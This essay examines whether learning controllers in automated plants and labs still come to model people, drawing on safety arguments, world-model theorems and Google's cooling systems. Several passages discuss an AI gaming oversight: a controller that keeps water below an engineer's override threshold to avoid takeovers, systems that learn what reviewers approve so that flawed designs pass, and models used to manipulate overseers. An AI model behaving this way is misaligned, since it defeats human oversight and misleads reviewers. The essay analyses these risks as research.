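# Learning in automated laboratories and plants with few people present: does the agent still learn to model humans?

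## Human models and the case for agents without them

Could a controller that has no camera and has never processed text learn anything about people? One example is software that learns by trial and error to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a large office building. Every five minutes it receives the temperatures and flows of the water going to and from the rooms, and the temperature of the air outside. It responds with a few setpoints, which are target values (chilled water at 7 °C, say) that simpler equipment then tries to reach. Its training score goes up when the plant uses less electricity and down when the rooms get too warm.

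A controller that runs a chilled-water plant probably still learns a little about people. Bodies, lights and computers give off heat, so the returning water is warmer on weekday mornings than on Sundays. This weekly pattern comes from human schedules rather than the physics of water, and a controller that keeps a memory of past readings and starts chilling early on Mondays has learned part of it. The readings can also reflect one person's habits. If the night engineer tends to take over by hand whenever the outgoing water passes 9 °C, and each takeover lowers the controller's score, training may lead it to keep the water below 9 °C at night. The controller would then be acting, in a thin sense, on a prediction of what the engineer does, even though it has no concept of an engineer.

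Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm, would prefer such systems to know very little about people. Cooling plants, fusion machines, chip layout and robotic laboratories seem like natural places to train them, since the work is technical and few people are present. But an agent trained there may not end up ignorant of people. Whether it does depends first on what counts as knowing about them.

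### A matter of degree

A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts or represents what people want, believe or do. Chatbot developers often deliberately build an explicit model of human approval by training a separate network to predict how a person would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this network rates highly. A language model contains a much broader human model, because predicting the next line of an apology or a sales pitch requires some understanding of the writer.

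Some agents may learn about people even though nobody meant to teach them. A plant controller might come to anticipate an override, when an operator or a safety system takes control away from it. The Monday pattern is a fainter trace of people, since the agent learns only a statistical regularity, that the water is warm at a certain hour. It is hard to say where on this scale a human model begins, and probably not worth trying. It is more useful to ask how much an agent has learned about people and whether that would help it outside its task. Knowing office hours helps with cooling, for example, but not with persuading a guard to open a door.

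### The parts of a learning agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains one by trial and error, in steps. At step *t* the agent receives an observation (the temperatures and flows), takes an action (the setpoints) and then gets a single number, the reward *r*ₜ. For the cooling plant the reward might be minus the kilowatt-hours used in the last five minutes, minus ten for every degree by which the rooms exceed their limit. If the plant used 40 kilowatt-hours and the rooms are half a degree too warm, that comes to −45. Training adjusts the agent so that it tends to earn a high total over time:

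*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward five hours (60 steps) away still counts about 55 percent as much as an immediate one. So the agent can get more total reward by cooling the building before dawn for people who arrive at eight.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Its world model, if it has one, is what it uses internally to predict the results of its actions. Not every agent has a separate component for this, but theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model in some form. An accurate world model of the cooling plant has to account for whatever changes the readings. If people change them, it has to account for people somehow, even if only as a temporary rise in the heat load.

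Trial and error on a working plant is slow and can break things, so engineers often use offline RL, which learns a policy from recorded operation instead of live experiment. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a shift of operators, a fixed set of rules or an earlier agent. The record holds no direct evidence about actions the behaviour policy never took, so offline methods generally keep the new policy close to the old one where data are sparse. When the old policy was a team of people, the new agent is partly learning to do what they did.

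A human-sparse setting is a training setting in which people cause few of the events that affect the agent's reward during operation, even if they built all the equipment and chose the goal.

### Why anyone would want an agent ignorant of people

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for agents without human models. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and they noticed that nearly all the practical research on making it safe relied on human models. The usual plan was to have the system learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval, and then deliver it. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry starts from the fact that a model trained on human approval captures how people judge what is in front of them, with limited time and information, rather than what they would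 want on reflection.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is designing a mass transit system for a new city. The designers run an AI system on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the designers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it models people. If it models transit and little else, the fact that a plan looks good is decent evidence that it is good. But if it also models what reviewers like, the plan may look good because it suits the reviewers.

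As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 95 percent of the time. Suppose a second system differs only in having learned what reviewers respond to, so that they approve 60 percent of its bad designs. Half its designs are still good, but an approved one is good only about 61 percent of the time. The reviewers would notice only that they now approve 78 designs in a hundred instead of 50, which they might well take for progress.

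Kumar and Garrabrant called what is lost here an independent audit, and compared its loss to teaching to the test. When a student drills past papers instead of studying the material, her score increasingly reflects her skill at exams rather than what she knows.

The problem remains even without human models. When reviewers reject a strange design, engineers debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds the surviving version may be one whose flaws the reviewers miss. In this redesign loop, people inspect a trained agent, change its reward, constraints or data, and train it again. Kumar and Garrabrant thought the loop exerted much weaker pressure than training itself, where the push towards approval comes far more often. That seems right for a handful of rounds, but it is less reassuring for a plant whose engineers have retuned the reward every month for years.

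The audit argument applies when reviewers rely on human judgement and have no independent measure of success. This condition does not always hold in physical settings. A cooling plant has an electricity meter, and an agent's knowledge of its reviewers does not change the reading on an accurate meter. Pump wear and safety margins in weather the plant has not yet experienced are harder to measure, so engineers must still judge what looks reasonable.

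Kumar and Garrabrant's other large concern was bugs in implementing a sound theory. Faulty behaviour that depends on human preferences is likely to be worse than faulty behaviour that does not. Their toy example was a flipped sign, which would make a system built to pursue what people value pursue the opposite. A puzzle-solver with the same bug would just be bad at puzzles. Something close to their example happened at OpenAI the same year. While its researchers were tuning the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have reduced the text to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term, which kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write it while the researchers slept.

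A good psychological model of what overseers will overlook also makes manipulation much easier, whether the system is hiding an activity from them or persuading them to allow it. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system that models people accurately is only a short step from one that uses the model against them. They added that a system with human values accurately encoded could become a target for threats, since others could gain by threatening what it cares about. They also raised two more speculative worries. One, "mind crime", is that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. The other is that a system modelling goal-directed people might come to contain goal-directed subsystems of its own, though they thought this added risk was small.

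These arguments apply to different amounts of human modelling. The Monday pattern is useless for manipulation. A controller that has learned which readings make the night engineer step in is slightly different, because it could prevent those readings without keeping the plant healthy. It can learn this from the correlation between a sensor and an override, without modelling the engineer's psychology.

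Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it is not clear how to put a powerful system to good use if it has no model of what people want. Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, later debated whether this drawback is acceptable. One later version of the proposal to avoid human models, STEM AI, would train systems only on science and engineering. Kumar and Garrabrant also warned that tasks which seem independent of people still leak a little information about their origins in human motives. For example, a transit system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. A leak is information about people that reaches an agent through a task that is not about people. The cooling controller has at least two such leaks.

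They nevertheless thought the choice worth making early, because they believed human modelling should be done very well or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with their own point about leaks. If some information always gets through, "not at all" is impossible, and the practical choice is between more and less human modelling. To reduce it, they suggested changing where agents train. They thought an agent trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

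### Learning from experience instead of from people

The industry did the opposite over the next few years, training large language models on as much human writing as it could collect. In 2025, concern about capability prompted a prominent argument for changing course. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argued that AI agents will come to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

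They argue that imitation limits what an agent can learn. The best human data in mathematics, coding and science will run out, and it does not contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Any fixed method of generating more data becomes inadequate as the agent improves, whereas the data an agent produces by acting improves with it. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

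Rewards have to change as well. If an expert judges a proposed experiment before anyone has run it, the agent can never find a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted, such as the tensile strength of a material, carbon dioxide levels, or energy consumption. They describe agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years and plan with a world model that they keep correcting. One of their examples is a scientific agent that operates a robotic arm in a laboratory. They list data-centre cooling among the tasks that RL had already mastered, in simulation and with a clear reward.

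If they are right, developers will want settings where measurements are plentiful and no person has to give the rewards, regardless of their views on safety. Plants and laboratories fit that description well. So the question of what an agent learns about people there arises even if no one adopts Kumar and Garrabrant's programme.

But people can be part of the experience an agent learns from. Silver and Sutton point out in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, which includes its experience of people. A grounded reward can be a person's report that a cake was tasty, and a health assistant's world model might predict what its user will say next. Silver and Sutton also count it as a safety benefit that an agent could notice when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and adjust. An agent that can do that has quite a good human model, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant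 would have liked to keep out.

Both men have since started companies, and their plans have the same ambiguity. Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe an agent with no pre-training and no human data, which learns only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They are investors explaining why they backed the company, so this is a statement of intent. In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said he would place agents in simulations where they learn to pursue goals and collaborate with one another. He expects to be able to observe how an agent treats others there, including less intelligent ones. An agent trained that way might know nothing about humans in particular but still have a lot of practice at predicting other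 minds, and it is an open question how much of that would carry over to people.

*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company raised a seed round of $1.1 billion in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, and had made six senior hires by September, four of them former colleagues of Silver's at Google DeepMind. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing.

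In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the company eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on only 20 watts, with the agent learning and planning as events unfold. None of this coverage describes a trained agent from either company, so for now we know where two well-known researchers are heading but little about what their agents will learn.

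Sutton and Javed are more sceptical of simulation than Silver. In the podcast episode Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed asked how many engineers it takes to build a simulator good enough to train a self-driving car, and pointed out that those engineers have to keep repairing it whenever it departs from reality. He would rather have the agent learn its own model without them. That would remove one source of human influence, but others would remain. Sutton argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent partly because it contains so many other agents, and he said that other people's minds matter to us and that no one can simulate them. Javed was happy for an agent's experience to include human culture. Both founders want an agent that learns about people for itself.

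### Where people come in, and what to ask about it

People can influence an agent in a plant or laboratory in three ways. Most visibly, operators override the agent while it runs and change the load or the schedule, and when the training data come from past operation, their decisions may be the behaviour policy. People also influence the agent through the things they have made, even when the building is empty. A chiller plant has the layout some engineer found sensible, a simulator contains its programmers' assumptions, and a circuit that an agent must arrange on a chip reflects the habits of the team that designed it. Finally, people set the goals. Somebody decided that a degree of excess warmth is as bad as using ten kilowatt-hours, and somebody will revise that figure after seeing how the agent responds to it. These revisions can shape the agent even if it doesn't observe them.

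Finding a route by which an agent could learn to model humans does not show that it has done so. Each route raises three separate questions: does the agent's input contain information about people, would using that information earn the agent more reward, and has the trained agent learned it?

The answers can differ for the night engineer, whose habit of stepping in at 9 °C is present in the readings. If her takeovers don't reduce the controller's reward, it gains nothing by using that information. If they do reduce its reward, using the information would help, but she may step in too rarely for the controller to learn the habit in training, at only four times among the year's 105,120 five-minute steps. A world model trained to predict every sensor may also come to encode which nights she works, because that helps it predict the water temperature, even though the policy doesn't use it. An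 engineer could settle the first question by examining the data and the second by comparing the best scores an agent can reach with and without the information, but the third requires examining the trained agent itself.

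## When an agent gains by modelling people

There are separate standard measures for how much information a controller's readings contain about people and how much the controller can gain by using it.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

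summed over every pair of values and counted in bits. Suppose an office is busy on half of all days, and its cooling load is high on exactly those days. Only two pairs ever occur (busy with high, quiet with low), each with probability ½, where independence would have given each of them ¼. The sum comes to log₂ 2, which is one bit. The formula contains no actions and no costs, so the answer is the same whether that bit would save a fortune or nobody could do anything with it.

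The value of information depends on the agent's possible actions and their costs. It is the lowest expected cost the agent can reach without the information, minus the lowest it can reach with it. More information never leaves an ideal decision-maker worse off, since the decision-maker can ignore it, but often there is no gain either.

### A plant that can cool in advance

Suppose the plant can pre-cool the building overnight at a cost of 10 units, regardless of the next day's load. If it doesn't, a high load costs 30 units and a low load costs nothing. High and low loads are equally likely, and people's schedules determine which occurs.

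A controller with no information about the coming day should always pre-cool, which costs 10 units, because skipping it costs 15 on average. With the schedule, it can pre-cool only before busy days, which lowers the average cost to 5. The schedule therefore saves 5 units a day.

If the controller has a load sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, skipping pre-cooling after a high reading would cost 27 on average, so the controller pre-cools at a cost of 10. After a low reading it skips pre-cooling, which costs 3 on average. The two readings are equally common, so the average cost is 6.5, and knowing the schedule as well would save another 1.5. With a perfect sensor the average cost is already 5, and knowing the schedule saves nothing. The schedule still shares a full bit of information with the load, but the sensor already provides that bit.

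| What the controller already has | Expected cost | What the schedule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 |
| A sensor right 65% of the time | 10 | 5 |
| A sensor right 90% of the time | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| A perfect sensor | 5 | 0 |

The 65 percent sensor is worthless for a different reason. Its readings share about 0.07 bits of information with the load, but a reading changes the decision only if it lowers the chance of a high load below a third. After a low reading, that chance is still 35 percent and skipping pre-cooling would cost 10.5, so the controller pre-cools every day.

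These values can change while the building stays the same. If a new tariff raises the cost of an unprepared busy day from 30 to 300, the 90 percent sensor is no longer good enough to act on, because skipping preparation after a low reading would cost 30 on average. The schedule is then worth 5 again, as it is on any day when the controller knows its perfect sensor has failed.

In the example, the controller receives the schedule as an extra input. Without a calendar, it would have to infer the schedule from the plant's readings, which limits what a human model can contribute. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that a prediction computed from an agent's inputs cannot improve on the best decision made directly from those inputs. They studied agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which one to run. A selector trained only to pick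 the winner was right on 79.4 percent of pairs, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models used as judges. By the same theorem, a human model built from water temperatures adds no evidence beyond the temperatures themselves. It may still make a good decision easier to compute, since the proof compares ideal decision rules rather than networks of limited size.

### Being right only about what changes the return

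How much can a world model leave out before the agent's performance suffers? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact answer. (One of the colleagues was the David Silver who now wants agents to learn from experience.) Many RL methods start from a guess *v*(*s*) of how good each state *s* is and improve it repeatedly. For a policy π, one round of improvement replaces the guess with

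*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*,*a*) + γ *v*(*s*′)]

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state *s*′. This is a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. They may disagree about everything else.

One model of an office might include 200 employees who arrive between eight and nine, each with habits and a favourite meeting room. Another might replace them with 20 extra kilowatts of heat during working hours. If both models give the same expected electricity use and discomfort for every way of running the plant that the agent will consider, they are value equivalent, and the agent has no reason based on its score to prefer the model with people.

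Grimm and colleagues also showed that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and that with enough of both, only the true model is left. In an environment with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions leave at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) dimensions in which the model's transition probabilities can vary. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 39,600 such dimensions before any policies or functions are added. Four policies and 50 functions leave at most 20,000, and four policies and 100 functions leave none.

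New goals generally bring new functions *v*, because they make different states good. A controller that only has to save electricity can rely on the heat curve. If it must also run the lifts, keep the air fresh and plan for a fire, the heat curve no longer gives the right updates, and the controller needs to know roughly how many people are on each floor.

Some agents learn more than their reward requires. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the usual ways of learning a model ignore how it will be used and may capture irrelevant parts of the environment. A controller could therefore encode the night engineer's roster without using it. Modelling irrelevant details can lead to worse decisions when the model's capacity is limited. Lee and colleagues constructed a case in which each outcome consists of one bit that matters and ten that don't, and the model has to describe all eleven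 with a single rate. An agent using this model chooses the worse option every time if the model is fitted to all eleven bits, but chooses correctly if it is fitted only to the relevant one.

### Agents that must cope with changed conditions

Value equivalence describes what an agent can safely leave out of its model. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does.

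*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and some of the variables. A shift is an outside change to a variable, such as something that makes the building busy, either for certain or with some probability. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent still decides optimally after every such shift, the entire network upstream of utility can be worked out from its decisions, including variables it cannot observe.

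The theorem assumes that the network includes every common cause of its variables, that the agent's decision does not affect utility through the environment, and that no single policy is best under all conditions. It also fails for a few finely balanced networks. The behaviour of a slightly suboptimal agent still determines an approximate network, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, though weak causal links may be missing.

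The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision changes. The pre-cooling plant satisfies the assumptions, since pre-cooling changes the bill but not the load. Suppose a busy day brings a high load only with some unknown probability *p*. The agent faces a mixture in which, with probability *q*, something makes the building busy, and otherwise something holds the load low. Skipping costs 30*qp* on average and pre-cooling costs 10, so an optimal agent starts to pre-cool when *q* passes 1/(3*p*). If the switch comes at *q* = 5/12, then *p* must be 0.8. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could therefore work out how likely a busy day is to cause a high load. A similar mixture gives the probability for quiet days, and if the two differ, the schedule affects the load. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the rest of the proof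 as an induction in which the agent must know how the direct causes of utility work, then how their causes work, and so on upstream.

The theorem covers a person only if she affects what the agent is scored on, so affecting a sensor alone is not enough. If her influence is weak and the agent is only nearly optimal, the agent's model may leave out the link to her. With a perfect load sensor, "pre-cool when the sensor reads high" is the best policy whatever happens to the schedule. One of the theorem's assumptions then fails, and the agent need not know about the schedule, which matches the schedule's value of zero. But Richens and Everitt count the loss of an input among the possible shifts, and an agent that also has to manage without its sensor must know what the schedule does.

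A wider range of conditions makes modelling people useful in the same way. In ordinary weeks the load follows the time of day and the day of the week, and a controller that has learned this pattern needs little else. The pattern fails on a public holiday, or after the firm moves to a four-day week, but the times when people actually come in still predict the load well.

The assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment excludes most plants, where the agent's job is to change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One of their examples is an industrial plant robot that handles tools and transforms products.

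### Agents that can pursue many goals

The second theorem keeps the conditions fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the state in full. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then fixes an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

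|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses either-or goals. One such goal could test the transition in which the night engineer takes over when the outgoing water is at 9 °C. With its first action, the agent must commit to either at most *k* takeovers in the next 100 visits to that state or more than *k*. A competent agent commits to the likelier outcome. As *k* rises from zero, its choice switches from "more" to "at most" somewhere near the typical number of takeovers. If it switches around 20, *P* is about 0.2. An imperfect agent's switching point is less exact, which is why the bound includes δ.

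With *n* = 101, δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value. But for a takeover with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited horizons or some failures may never need to learn such rare transitions. A fairly competent agent can therefore miss the influence of an engineer who seldom intervenes.

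They also proved that an agent that aims only at the next state needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The world models recovered from these agents still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

When a person is one cause among many, the agent has to learn less under this theorem than under the one about changed conditions. A transition probability averages over everything that happens between one state and the next. If warm water sometimes cools because the engineer stepped in and sometimes because the weather turned, the agent needs only the overall probability of cooling. Nor does it need to know how variables that change together cause one another. Carbon dioxide and heat both rise when an office fills up, and in an unchanging building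 an agent can pursue many goals knowing only that they rise together. But after someone improves the ventilation, a full office may have little carbon dioxide and just as much heat, and to cope with that change the agent has to know that people cause both. A new goal can also require the agent to model the engineer separately. For example, to get through a week of nights without a takeover, it needs to know how likely she is to take over in each state.

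### One reward, hidden people, uneven competence

Most plant controllers pursue a single goal, which requires little information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, starting from complete ignorance about it. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, they prove that learning the optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. For 1,000 states and 4 actions that is 2,000 bits, while a full description of the environment has almost four million free probabilities. The bits concern which action is best in each state, and how many of them relate to people depends on the plant.

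Even an agent with many goals can model some parts of its world better than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent's actions depend only on the current state and goal, no bound on its failure rate below 100% can hold for goals of every depth. They therefore certify the agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. For the takeover with *P* = 0.2, at the same depth and failure rate as before, their bound on the error is about 0.026 instead of 0.06. An agent that does well on goals involving the engineer's takeovers must model those takeovers accurately, but skill at balancing pumps is no evidence that it does.

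The engineer is also mostly out of sight, whereas Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended their theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. But Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton want are read off a meter, so they are goals about observations. Being good at them does not by itself require an agent to represent someone in a control room it cannot see.

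The agent may still have to remember signs of her. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that see only part of the environment and perform well on average rather than on every goal. Suppose two engineers share the night shifts. At 9 °C, one takes over 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The current readings are the same on either night, but readings from earlier in the evening reveal who is on duty. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of night has to make the same bet on both about whether the engineer will take over. It wins 90 percent of the time on one kind of night, which is the best possible, but only 10 percent on the other, where it could also have won 90 percent. On average it falls 44 percent short of the best score, exactly the minimum loss given by Nayebi's theorem for this case.

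An agent that avoids the loss must have some internal state that differs between the two engineers' nights. A single value for "takeover likely" could be enough. The agent needs this state only if its tasks include situations where the difference matters, because, as Nayebi stresses, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions that never affect its goals.

### Load curves and minds

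By this point the agent may have learned how heat varies with the hour, how likely it is that an engineer will take over at each temperature, and a marker for which engineer is on duty. These are models of humans only in a limited sense, because they represent people's effects. With a model of a mind, the agent would represent what the engineer believes and wants, and use that to predict what she will do.

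The two approaches give different predictions when something new happens. Suppose the engineer hears that the thermometer reads two degrees too high. She will probably now wait until it shows 11 °C before taking over. An agent with only the takeover curve still expects her to take over at 9 °C, but an agent that represents her belief about the thermometer and her wish to protect the equipment could predict the change the first time.

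The theorems establish knowledge of effects, in the form of probabilities that link events to one another. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In their illustration, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine or find an engineer and alert her, and the engineer appears simply as a state to reach. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what follows from each action does not in general settle counterfactuals. An example is what the engineer would have done last night at 8 °C, given that she took over at 9 °C. People make such judgements all the time when they work out someone's motives.

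Richens and Everitt's result comes closest to requiring a model of minds, because their theorem covers hidden causes, and a belief can be a hidden cause. If the network includes the engineer's trust in the thermometer, and the agent must perform well whenever that trust changes, it must have learned how her trust affects her takeovers. They describe agents as systems that would act differently if they knew the consequences of their actions had changed. They also note that many methods for discovering causes assume that each mechanism stays the same when others change, which amounts to assuming that no agents are present. That is reasonable for a pump, but an engineer may well behave differently once she hears that a takeover now costs her department money. An agent that has to handle changes in what people know or what they are paid for therefore needs more than a load curve. Even so, the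 theorem shows only that the agent has learned a table from beliefs to actions, and an agent could store a short table case by case without anything like an understanding of people.

Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which, in an environment with several agents, one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and derive the best policies for the others. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), made the claim without those conditions, though its method requires someone to list all the variables beforehand. In a plant, this would tell an observer what the engineer should do, given her aims. It would predict what she will do only if she acts optimally, and it would include her beliefs only if someone had listed them as variables.

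Whether a model of her mind is worth having again depends on the value of the information it adds. In the pre-cooling example, suppose a simple curve based on the calendar and the weather predicts busy days correctly 90 percent of the time. Even a model that predicted attendance perfectly from people's reasons for coming to the office could then save at most another 1.5 units a day. A controller with limited capacity might gain more by learning about its pumps.

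An agent has more to gain from modelling people when they respond to what it does. Suppose the engineer notices that the water now always hovers just under her 9 °C limit, and she lowers the limit to 8 °C. The takeover curve is now wrong because the controller acted on it, and a new curve will be accurate only until she adjusts the limit again. If this happens often enough to reduce the controller's reward, the controller has something to gain by anticipating her next adjustment, and representing what she is trying to achieve would help it do that.

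## Cooling and process plants and their operators

The night engineer is a made-up example, but learning controllers have worked alongside real operators for about ten years. Many of them cool data centres, buildings full of servers that turn nearly all their electricity into heat. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and cooling accounts for 7 to 30 percent of a data centre's use. Even a modest saving is worthwhile, but overheated servers are expensive, so operators have given up control in stages.

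Google started in 2016 with a system that only gave advice. It predicted how efficiently a site would run under different settings, and operators vetted its recommendations and carried them out themselves. ACHR News' *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill* (2016) describes a test in which Google switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre. The energy used for cooling fell by 40 percent, and the site's total overhead, meaning electricity that doesn't go to the servers, fell by 15 percent. Evans and Gao announced the result in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016).

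A suggestion from such a system reaches the plant only if an operator agrees to it. The operators themselves asked for more automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more machines, but found that carrying them out took too much effort. By August 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly in several data centres.

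Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings, and picked the one with the lowest predicted use that satisfied a list of safety constraints the operators had defined. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings against a second list before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would go back to its fixed rules. At launch the system used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the plants had used historically. Nine months later the saving was around 30 percent, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. A comparison with past performance is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test, because other things at a site can change over nine months.

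The 2018 description covers a system that was then only months old, and it is no guide to what cools Google's servers in 2026. Google's engineers published a much fuller account of a related controller, which is the best source on what such an agent can learn about people.

### How BCOOLER picks a setting

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, to adapt the data-centre algorithm to ordinary buildings. Their agent, BCOOLER, controls a plant much like the one in the earlier examples. Chillers cool the water that circulates through the building, and cooling towers release the heat outside.

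The agent acts every five minutes, and its reward is minus the energy the plant used in that time. It receives 50 sensor readings, which the engineers selected from 176. It controls 12 variables, including the temperature of the water leaving each chiller (between about 4 and 11 °C), the flow through the pumps, and the number of cooling towers in use.

BCOOLER's networks take the current readings and a proposed action and predict 25 numbers. None of the networks outputs an action. One of the 25 numbers is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that will be reached in that time by sensors on which the building's managers have set limits. The engineers trained ten networks of the same design, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the data. The ten networks' predictions are usually close together in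 situations similar to the training data and further apart in unfamiliar ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

To choose an action, the agent first generates up to 100,000 candidates that satisfy 59 constraints on the actions themselves. It then removes any candidate whose predicted reading, plus one standard deviation, would break one of the 24 limits on sensor readings. For example, if the water must stay at or below 7 °C, a candidate with a predicted peak of 6.8 °C is kept if the standard deviation is 0.1 °C, but removed if it is 0.3 °C. The agent then takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power, again adding one standard deviation to penalize uncertainty. About one time in twenty it explores instead, choosing at random but favoring actions that look promising and uncertain. The building's control system checks the chosen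 action and can alter it before the equipment receives it.

The engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data up to that day. They wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, rather than leaving that to the networks. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, which is well beyond a 15-minute forecast.

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites. BCOOLER and Trane's own rules controlled the cooling on alternate days, and the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at a university campus and 13 percent less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, so the savings might have been larger at an average plant. The savings grew over the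 trial, perhaps because the networks had more data, but software fixes and cooler autumn weather could also explain this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as a real case of RL in commercial cooling, but notes that the evidence is two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as RL unless a public first-hand source shows that the system was more than predictive control, which plans with a forecasting model. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call the two systems' core algorithms similar. The dispute is partly about what to label RL, since BCOOLER also forecasts the results of many actions and picks the best. What an agent can learn about people depends more on how far ahead it predicts and which records it learns from than on that label.

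### The people around BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues point out that cooling demand in a commercial building changes often as people come and go, whereas in a Google data centre it is fairly stable. The building's heat load roughly follows a daily and a weekly cycle, so BCOOLER's readings contain information about people's schedules.

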